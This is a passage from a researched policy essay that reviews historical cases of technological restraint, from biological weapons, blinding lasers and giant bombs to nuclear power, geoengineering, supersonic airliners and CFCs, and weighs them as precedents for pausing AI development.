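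Iraq built and tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran, and gave up after running into technical and political obstacles. Unlike the other states, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to rely on instead, though it was already using chemical weapons against Iranian troops.

States have held back from radiological weapons ever since without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to get a ban through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva but failed, partly because nobody could agree on what a radiological weapon was. The historians now worry about Russia's interest in nuclear weapons that maximize contamination. In an article for the European Leadership Network, they also raised the concern that attention to terrorists with "dirty bombs" has distracted people from the chance that a state will pursue radiological weapons again.

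This is a weak precedent for pausing AI. The weapon frightened people, and several governments spent substantial sums on it, but the weapon they gave up worked poorly compared with what they already had.

### Biological weapons

Germ weapons were much further along. By the late 1960s the US Army had stockpiled two toxins, three microbes meant to make soldiers too ill to fight, and two kinds of bacteria it classed as lethal, anthrax and tularemia. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the Army kept bomblets and spray tanks filled with these agents in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. In trials over the Pacific, clouds of live bacteria had infected caged monkeys on boats miles downwind. President Nixon ended the program on November 25, 1969, after 25 years of work.

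Nixon gave up biological weapons, warning that they could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A six-month review by the National Security Council had concluded that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. A cloud of bacteria drifts with the wind, and its victims can keep fighting for days before they fall ill. The United States could also deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. According to the speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that if anyone used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em".

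The US government also faced political pressure. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had already brought protests. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued on strategic grounds that germ weapons were cheap, so if the United States perfected them, it would mostly help countries that couldn't afford nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the leading power gains by not showing other countries that a technology works.

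Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This goes much further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only their use. But the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

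The Soviet Union helped write the convention and broke it from the start. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Biopreparat came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and ordered it to end. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

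Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had hidden their program as well. Without inspections, the United States couldn't easily have proved that it was telling the truth.

This case is stronger than the radiological one, because the United States gave up a weapon it had finished and stockpiled, and kept to that decision even after it had reason to suspect that its main rival was cheating. According to their own review, the Americans gave up very little. The Soviet leadership evidently disagreed, since it spent nearly two decades on weapons of the same kind while it had thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon also had good reason to play down what he was giving up, so I would not treat the American review as settling whether germ weapons were useful.

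### Weather modification

From March 1967 to July 1972, American aircrews tried to increase rainfall over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. They flew about 2,600 missions, mostly over Laos, under the code name Popeye, and released silver iodide and lead iodide into the clouds. Very cold water droplets freeze onto particles of these compounds, and the ice grows until it is heavy enough to fall. The planners hoped a longer monsoon would slow the trucks with mud and landslides.

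Cloud seeding can't produce rain from a clear sky, and when rain does fall, it is very hard to tell how much would have fallen anyway. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that rainfall had risen by up to 30 percent in limited areas. The roads were already wet and under heavy bombing, so nobody could establish how the added rain affected the trucks.

Publicity ended the operation. The columnist Jack Anderson revealed it in 1971, and Seymour Hersh described it at length in the New York Times on July 3, 1972. The last mission took place two days later. Senator Claiborne Pell pushed for a treaty, and the Senate passed a resolution in favor of one in 1973. Pentagon officials did not give a full account until a secret hearing in 1974. Critics worried less about muddy roads than about future weapons, such as hurricanes or droughts that one country might direct at another.

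The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in May 1977, prohibits hostile uses of environmental modification that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member. The negotiators agreed that "widespread" means several hundred square kilometers and "long-lasting" means months or about a season. Anything below all three thresholds is still lawful, and lawyers could argue whether Operation Popeye would have been illegal. The convention doesn't restrict research or peaceful use, and many countries, above all China, now seed clouds to fill reservoirs or protect crops from hail.

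Nobody has shown that a member has broken the convention. Keeping to it has been easy, because almost fifty years later no one can steer a hurricane. The treaty is a decent example of governments banning a use of a technology while its most dangerous forms were still speculative. It provides little evidence about whether governments would keep to the ban if those forms started to work.

### Blinding lasers

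Blinding lasers worked. The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so a fairly modest device can destroy someone's sight from far away in a fraction of a second. By 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Its official purpose was to disable enemy sights and cameras, but it could also blind the person looking through them. The Chinese arms maker Norinco was advertising a portable laser for export that could injure eyes at two or three kilometers.

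Sweden began asking for a ban on blinding lasers in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held a series of expert meetings on them from 1989 to 1991. The Pentagon resisted for years because armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and it didn't want a ban that would turn every accidental eye injury into a war crime. Human Rights Watch published details of American laser weapon programs in 1995. That September, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people, and the Army canceled a rifle-mounted laser system a few weeks later.

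On October 13, 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The wording, which met the Pentagon's concern, exempts accidental blinding by lasers that have another legitimate purpose, such as attacking optical equipment. It also permits "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm the eyes. The protocol doesn't forbid countries from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers.

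The main argument for the ban on blinding weapons was moral. Campaigners said that blinding a soldier for life was crueler than anything a battle required. Armies had their own reasons to agree. The weapons were cheap, and an army's own pilots and gunners, who depend on their eyes, would have been obvious targets. Armies also gave up little, because a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot instead.

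More than a hundred states have joined the protocol banning blinding lasers, and no army has openly used one in war since. This is probably the clearest of the weapons cases, because the technology was ready, two major powers had products close to the market, and governments banned it before any army had come to depend on it. Its weakness as an example is that states lost little by giving the weapon up.

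### Teller's bomb

Work on the ten-gigaton bomb went further than Maas's phrase "left on the drawing board" suggests. In July 1954 Edward Teller told the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two designs. The first, a 1,000-megaton bomb called Gnomon, would set off the second, a 10,000-megaton bomb called Sundial. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) cites minutes in which one adviser objected that Sundial "would contaminate the earth". The chairman, I. I. Rabi, thought the proposal was an advertising stunt.

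Livermore took it more seriously than Rabi did. The laboratory had produced at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype in 1956 (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). The test never happened, and nobody outside the government can say for certain why, because officials have blacked out almost every word of the reports they released.

The general case against such bombs is clearer. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so the damaged area grows with the yield to the power of two thirds. A 10-megaton bomb does moderate damage out to 9.4 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb does the same out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb therefore damages about 4.6 times the area with ten times the energy and roughly ten times the weight. Ten separate 10-megaton bombs could cover ten times the area. This rule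 no longer holds at a gigaton, because much of the blast escapes through the top of the atmosphere.

The Air Force studied bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons in 1958. Its staff concluded that a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but wasn't desirable, because the fallout might spread beyond the enemy's borders and there was perhaps nowhere to test it. The Air Force Council postponed taking a position. This is about the closest thing in the records to a considered rejection of a gigaton bomb.

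In 1957 the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission asked President Eisenhower whether such a bomb was consistent with moral law. Eisenhower ordered a study, which advised against the bomb, mostly because it would bring bad publicity. The study found that using it would be morally no different from using any other weapon of mass destruction. Eisenhower then limited the total yield of the 1958 tests to 15 megatons, which ruled out testing the bomb.

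Soviet restraint in the same years did not last. Soviet engineers had a giant bomb ready in the fall of 1956, but officials postponed the test because they couldn't predict its effects, and in 1958 they ordered the bomb taken apart. The casing survived, and when Nikita Khrushchev wanted to look tough in 1961, the designers put a new 100-megaton design into it in about four months. They tested the bomb that October at half strength, and the 50-megaton blast is still the largest explosion people have ever set off.

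American planners publicly denounced the test but privately wanted a similar weapon. In March 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara formally requested the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. But President Kennedy was also negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and very large bombs can't be tested underground because the fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles, deeper than any mine. The United States therefore couldn't accept the ban and still test such a bomb. Kennedy chose the treaty, and McNamara told Congress that the country had "no great interest" in such weapons, although his department privately thought them "significantly superior" for destroying deep bunkers.

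The large bombs have some value as a precedent because military leaders wanted them and gave them up, at least in part, for an agreement with a rival. But that value is limited if, as Wellerstein argues, neither side shied away from the destructive power itself and huge bombs were just harder to use. The American arsenal reached about 20,000 megatons in 1960, as much as two of Teller's bombs, but divided among smaller weapons.

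### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered airplane could in principle stay in the air for days without refueling. The United States worked on one from 1946 to 1961. The General Accounting Office put the total cost at about $1.04 billion, which the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission split almost evenly. Engineers ran jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground and studied how to shield a crew from a reactor in flight, but they never built a prototype or flew an airplane on nuclear power.

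The auditors described a program that alternated between doing research and rushing to produce a weapon for the Air Force. The commission once waited more than two years for a decision it needed from the Pentagon. The government spent about $17 million on buildings it used very little or not at all.

Kennedy canceled the nuclear-powered aircraft program in March 1961. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that he called a militarily useful aircraft a "very remote" prospect and said even a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars. General Electric, one of the main contractors, disagreed about the prospects and blamed the cancellation on the lack of any specific military requirement for a slow airplane with great endurance. The two explanations are reasonably compatible. By 1961 bombers could refuel in the air, and long-range missiles could reach the Soviet Union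 in half an hour.

Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog attributes the end of nuclear aircraft to risk as well as cost. A crash would have scattered reactor fuel over the ground, but Kennedy's stated reasons for ending the program were cost and doubts about its usefulness. The program ended despite the perceived threat of a rival. In December 1958, Aviation Week had wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. No country has built an operational nuclear-powered aircraft since.

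### The cases side by side

| Case | Military usefulness, as judged at the time | Available substitutes | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| National nuclear weapons programs | Very high for states facing a serious threat | An ally's nuclear weapons; for some, conventional forces | Varied: allied protection, outside pressure, cost, change of government |
| Radiological weapons | Promising in the 1940s, poor by the 1950s | Chemical and nuclear weapons | Better weapons won the money |
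| Biological weapons, United States | Low according to the 1969 review, though the weapons were ready | Nuclear weapons for deterrence | Little expected military loss, plus fear of uncontrollable effects and of spread to other countries |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | High enough to justify a huge secret program | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Did not stop in 1972; Yeltsin ordered an end in 1992, after defectors had exposed the program |
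| Weather modification | Uncertain; nobody could measure the effect on supplies | Bombing the roads | Press exposure, then a treaty |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate, with a risk to one's own troops | Guns, dazzlers, lasers aimed at equipment | Moral objection to permanent blinding |
| Gigaton bombs | Very low | Many smaller bombs | No sensible use; the exact reason for ending Gnomon is still secret |
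| Bombs of 50 to 100 megatons, United States | Disputed; useful against deep bunkers | Several smaller bombs | Test ban treaty and difficulty of delivery |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Low by 1961 | Missiles, refueling in the air | Cost and poor prospects |

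## What happened to nuclear power, geoengineering, supersonic flight and CFCs?

Only governments buy gigaton bombs, so when they lost interest, nobody else wanted to build them. Civilian technologies are a harder test of restraint because companies can sell them to the public. Nuclear power and geoengineering are two of the three cases that AI Impacts has investigated. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote both studies, concluded that some countries give up billions of dollars a year to avoid these technologies. His numbers are mostly sound, but his explanations are less well supported. AI Impacts hasn't investigated supersonic airliners or the refrigerants known as CFCs.

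### Nuclear power in four countries

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. Heninger notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts) that they have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. His case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), compares the United States with Italy, Germany and France.

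Italy abandoned nuclear power most completely. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent on each. The country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned to build new ones, but in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan.

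In Germany, local opposition to a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. No new construction began after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens chose a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government backed away from before ordering a faster one after Fukushima. The last reactors closed in April 2023. AI Impacts gives the nuclear share of German electricity in 2010 as 30 percent in one place and 20 percent in another. The lower figure is about right.

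France, by contrast, expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis. Pierre Messmer's government announced a huge building program without a parliamentary debate, and reactors came to supply about 70 percent of the country's electricity. France also had large anti-nuclear protests, but they achieved much less.

Utilities in the United States stopped ordering nuclear reactors because they had become too expensive, though the country never banned nuclear power. Construction on every completed US reactor began in 1978 or earlier, except for two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where it began in 2013. Heninger calls this almost a de facto moratorium. Whether it counts as restraint depends on why the costs rose.

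### Why American reactors became so expensive

Analysts usually compare "overnight" construction costs, which leave out the interest that builds up during construction. According to AI Impacts, American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Heninger's colleague Korzekwa (2023) puts the cost increase at tenfold and attributes it to safety oversight.

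The size of the increase is well supported. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) also finds a roughly tenfold rise in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s. The largest data set, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. The political scientist Pielke uses it in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* and reports a rise from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000. But individual plants varied a great deal. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, begun in 1977, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

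There is decent evidence that regulation was an important cause. Pielke reports that the number of federal guides on reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reactors under construction at the time had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier. Overnight costs exclude interest, so the difference can't just reflect interest that built up during delays.

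But saying that regulation raised costs tenfold overstates its effect. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. New safety rules and bad planning each caused some of this work. A survey of workers at six plants found that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials, or crews from different trades were in each other's way.

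The same team modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Another 30 percent or so came from redesign, which was partly for safety, and most of the rest came from falling productivity that no rule had directly required. The true share for safety is therefore probably above 30 percent. The building's direct costs are only 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's, so these percentages can't be applied to the entire tenfold rise.

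Other analysts put more weight on the market. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, but growth slowed sharply after 1973, and utilities found they had ordered more plants than they needed. High interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s especially hurt projects that took ten years to build.

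Natural gas became cheap with the fracking boom of the late 2000s, too late to explain why reactor orders collapsed in the 1970s. But cheap gas helps explain why utilities didn't return to nuclear power and why they closed some working reactors. Merrifield (2020), a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Congress that many of the closures came from falling gas prices, subsidized renewables or both.

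China's experience suggests that nuclear plants are not inherently expensive to build. Liu and colleagues find that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly flat. China standardized its reactors, kept its rules stable and replaced imported parts with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much. Reactors there take five to six years to build. In December 2025, China had 26 reactors under construction and the United States had none (Aris, 2025, *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall*).

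France's nuclear program controlled costs less well than its admirers suggest. Liu and colleagues put the rise in French costs at twofold or more, and *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found substantial escalation even in this unusually successful program. A centralized, pro-nuclear state evidently avoided the American disaster, but its reactors didn't get cheaper. *French Lessons* (ITIF, 2025) reports that a recent French project ran more than €20 billion over budget.

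### The learning loop

Korzekwa suggests that nuclear power stayed expensive in the United States because the industry got too little practice building plants. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If opposition and regulation reduce the number of plants, each one costs more than it otherwise would, and customers order even fewer. On this account, restricting the use of a technology also slows its development, so the restraint partly sustains itself.

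Economists measure this effect with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. They fit the curve C = a·x^b, where C is unit cost, x is cumulative production, and a and b are constants. The learning rate is then 1 − 2^b. At a rate of 23 percent, a product costs 77 percent as much after one doubling and about 59 percent as much after two. A negative rate means unit cost rises as production accumulates.

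Korzekwa's source, *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017), reanalyzed the data from Lovering and colleagues. It split each country's history at the point when its costs began to rise, which was the late 1960s in the United States and somewhat later elsewhere.

| Country | Learning rate before the turn | Learning rate after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
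| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | No reactors yet | 33% |

Lang's figures show that costs began to rise, but they don't establish the feedback loop. Lang says the paper doesn't explore what caused the change, although it later suggests that fear of nuclear power was a likely root cause. A shortage of new plants also can't have started the increase. Construction starts around the world kept accelerating until about 1970 and peaked in 1976, so American costs began to climb while the industry was getting more practice than ever.

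The early fall in costs may not have come from ordinary learning either. Koomey and colleagues object that it came from small demonstration reactors and from "turnkey" plants, which manufacturers sold complete at a fixed price. General Electric and Westinghouse lost a lot of money on those contracts, so the low prices partly reflected a sales strategy. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for each of four standard American designs as utilities built more plants. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

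The loop better explains what happened after orders stopped. When work began at Vogtle in 2013, few people in the United States had ever built a reactor. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that attributes the plant's enormous overruns partly to an inexperienced workforce and found that the second reactor was cheaper to build than the first. South Korea's falling costs also fit, though the figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and no outsider has audited them. Lack of practice probably helped keep American reactors expensive, but something else made them expensive in the first place.

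### What the missing reactors would have been worth

AI Impacts estimates that the United States gives up about $16 billion a year in direct savings by not replacing more coal power with nuclear. Heninger assumes that, under better rules, nuclear electricity would cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so switching a fifth of that, or 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion.

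The same switch would prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year. Heninger uses Our World in Data's estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours) for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Lower carbon emissions would be worth about another $30 billion a year.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on replacing coal. Coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so the calculation requires nuclear power to replace every coal plant in the country. If reactors replaced gas instead, the direct savings would be marginal by Heninger's own account, and lives saved would fall to about 2,000 a year. The assumed price of nuclear power is also optimistic. One of his two ways to reach it assumes that Americans could build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans, an assumption that relies on the unaudited data.

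For Germany, Heninger uses a study by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha. According to his summary, closing about half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution killed about 1,100 more people each year. The benefit, in less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion. In their final version, published in 2022, the economists put the total cost, including the deaths, at 3 to 8 billion euros a year. Their estimate is the best of the national ones because they could compare what German power plants did with what the plants would probably have done without the closures.

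The Italian figure is weaker because it comes from a government that wanted to bring nuclear power back. That government claimed that abandoning nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion. Heninger converts this to €1.8 billion a year, but dividing it by the 21 years between the referendum and the 2008 election gives about €2.4 billion a year.

Lang claims much more, that building reactors faster worldwide could have prevented 4.2 to 9.5 million deaths by 2015. The lower figure assumes that the world kept adding reactors at the mid-1980s pace and they all replaced coal. Lang counts 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power. With the 25 that Heninger uses, the 4.2 million would fall to about 1.7 million. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that the stagnation after Three Mile Island caused 2.3 million deaths.

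Lang's cost projections are harder to believe. Lang calculates that if the early learning rate had continued, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of $3,881. That is half the lowest price AI Impacts quotes for a gas plant, though a reactor needs far more steel, concrete and inspection. Learning curves usually flatten before costs fall that far.

Even with these corrections, Germany and Italy clearly gave up something valuable. They did so by public decision, for safety reasons, while neighboring France showed that keeping nuclear power worked. The American case is larger but less clear, because regulation, weak demand and poor management all contributed. In all three cases, much of the loss was dirtier air, which utilities did not have to pay for. Governments and technology companies have recently returned to nuclear power, partly to supply data centers (Carnegie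 Endowment, 2026).

### Geoengineering

Heninger's study of geoengineering, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), deals with the most widely discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release fine particles about 20 kilometers up, where they would reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled it by about half a degree Celsius. The particles fall out within a few years, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling.

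Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 to 10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 to 10 trillion a year by mid-century. The cost estimate agrees with that of specialists Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner, who calculated in 2018 that a program would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. Wagner has since become more cautious about the practical side. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* (Hack, McNeill and colleagues, including Wagner, 2025) examines the difficulties of getting the particles into the stratosphere, including solid minerals that others had proposed in place of sulfates.

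The benefit estimate is much less certain. It assumes that geoengineering would prevent most of the expected damage from climate change. Reflecting sunlight wouldn't stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans, and it could shift rainfall from one region to another. AI Impacts also allows for indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year, mainly from lower solar power output and perhaps slower crop growth. The upper figure is at least ten times the cost of the flights. For a single large country, Heninger estimates a net gain of around $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global figure.

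Heninger considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. Tang and Kemp (2024) are more worried in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, and one of their main concerns is "termination shock". If a war or a pandemic stopped the flights, decades of hidden warming would return within a few years, while people were already dealing with the first disaster. This risk makes a ratio of trillions to billions seem too simple, though it doesn't show that geoengineering would be a mistake.

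Scientists long discouraged each other from working on geoengineering because they worried that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research on the ozone layer, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* calling for serious study. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on geoengineering rose from one or two a year before 2006 to more than 50 in 2009.

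"Taboo" slightly overstates the earlier disapproval. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had proposed the method in 1974, and the US National Academy of Sciences discussed it in a 1992 report. Korzekwa credits the change to the editor of a major climate journal, but Stephen Schneider, not Crutzen, edited *Climatic Change*. Crutzen's influence came from his scientific reputation, which if anything makes the case more striking. The norm depended on the disapproval of a small profession, and it weakened quickly once one of the profession's most respected members ignored it.

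Researchers found it harder to start outdoor geoengineering experiments than to publish papers. A British project called SPICE planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometer up and spray it into the air. The organizers canceled the test in 2012 amid a dispute over a patent application and a lack of rules for such research. A Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to release a small amount of material in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. Its first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would only have tested the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

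Neither test could have affected the climate. Opponents were trying to prevent a first step, and they succeeded. They also created a circular problem. Korzekwa notes that people oppose experiments partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that is difficult without experiments. The leader of the Harvard project had a scientific reason for wanting experiments. In remarks reproduced in *SAI Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, he said that computer models make the method look good, "I fear too good".

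Private companies have moved faster than universities. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico carrying small amounts of sulfur dioxide and began selling "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in October 2025. That is a large sum for a field that governments have barely funded, though far less than cooling the planet would cost. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million in 2025 to research on cooling methods, including some small outdoor experiments.

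Opposition has also grown. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025, partly because of conspiracy theories about aircraft trails, and many other state legislatures have since considered bills. In September 2025, 42 experts published a critical review of five schemes for cooling or protecting the polar regions, including aerosol injection. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign against the technology, publicized the review.

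No country has tried to cool the planet with geoengineering, but it is too early to call this great restraint, because the benefits Heninger counts are mostly decades away. The delay in research is more impressive. The experiments were cheap, yet a modest number of scientists and activists delayed them for more than a decade without a treaty or, in most places, a law.

### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options to buy it. Boeing won the American contract with a design for a plane larger and faster than Concorde, and the government agreed to pay most of the development cost.

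A supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sharp bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of sonic booms by producing 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with them. By 1971 some scientists also feared that exhaust from a large fleet would damage the ozone layer and cause skin cancer.

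Congress ended the supersonic airliner program in March 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding despite heavy lobbying by President Nixon. Environmental groups had campaigned hard against the plane, but some of their allies objected only to the subsidy. Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, attacked the plane as a waste of public money, and prominent economists agreed. Boeing could still have built it without federal funds but did not try. The vote is therefore poor evidence that people can stop a profitable technology, though Thierry uses it that way.

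The FAA rule of 1973 is a better example. It prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, to protect people on the ground from the noise. This closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles to supersonic flight before any airline had a supersonic plane. But Pan American and TWA had dropped their options on Concorde in January, a few months before the rule took effect. They could expect the rule, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but they were also worried about the plane's high operating costs.

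Britain and France went ahead anyway. Concorde began passenger service in 1976, mostly over the ocean, and only 14 of the planes ever flew for airlines. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. The United States lost little by holding back, because hardly anyone wanted to buy the planes other countries built. President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban in June 2025.

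### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were a commercial success for half a century. Chemists working for General Motors developed them in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs are neither, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs destroy ozone. The gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because each reaction leaves it unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

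American consumers began avoiding CFC sprays soon afterward, and the government banned most of them in 1978. CFCs were easy to replace in sprays, because pumps and other propellants worked well and often cost less, but harder to replace in refrigeration and electronics. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded. Without that threat, nobody had a reason to buy substitutes that would have cost more.

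British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten more years, and it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer couldn't gain much by refusing to join. In 1990 the members decided on a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and the rest of the world by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the agreement.

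The usual objection to this precedent, that industry already had substitutes, is only partly true. DuPont restarted its research in 1986 and said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. When governments signed the protocol, nobody was yet mass-producing a replacement for the CFC in car air conditioners and household refrigerators. The protocol's deadlines gave chemical companies a reason to finish the work, and the largest of them could expect to sell the new product at a higher price. In electronics, some manufacturers found they could clean circuits with water or skip the cleaning.

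Barnett and colleagues could still group CFCs with nuclear power as technologies that people gave up because something else did the same job. But the negotiators had to commit to limits on CFCs before they knew how good the replacements would be. They scheduled regular scientific and technical reviews so that the limits could be loosened if the substitutes failed. The reviews instead led the members to tighten the limits.

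## What happened to gene splicing, human cloning and deliberate-infection vaccine trials?

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside a living cell. Biologists first did this in bacteria in 1973, and by July 1974 leading researchers had asked everyone to stop the riskiest experiments. By comparison, thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol.

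The lists also include human cloning and vaccine challenge trials from biotechnology. People held back from these technologies because they objected morally or feared an accident, but some of the technologies also barely worked or had few customers.

### Gene splicing

Concern about gene splicing began with the work of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who was splicing DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors in rodents. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory pointed out that the tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and endanger laboratory workers. Berg couldn't rule this out and put off further work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents and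 weren't used to the precautions microbiologists take.

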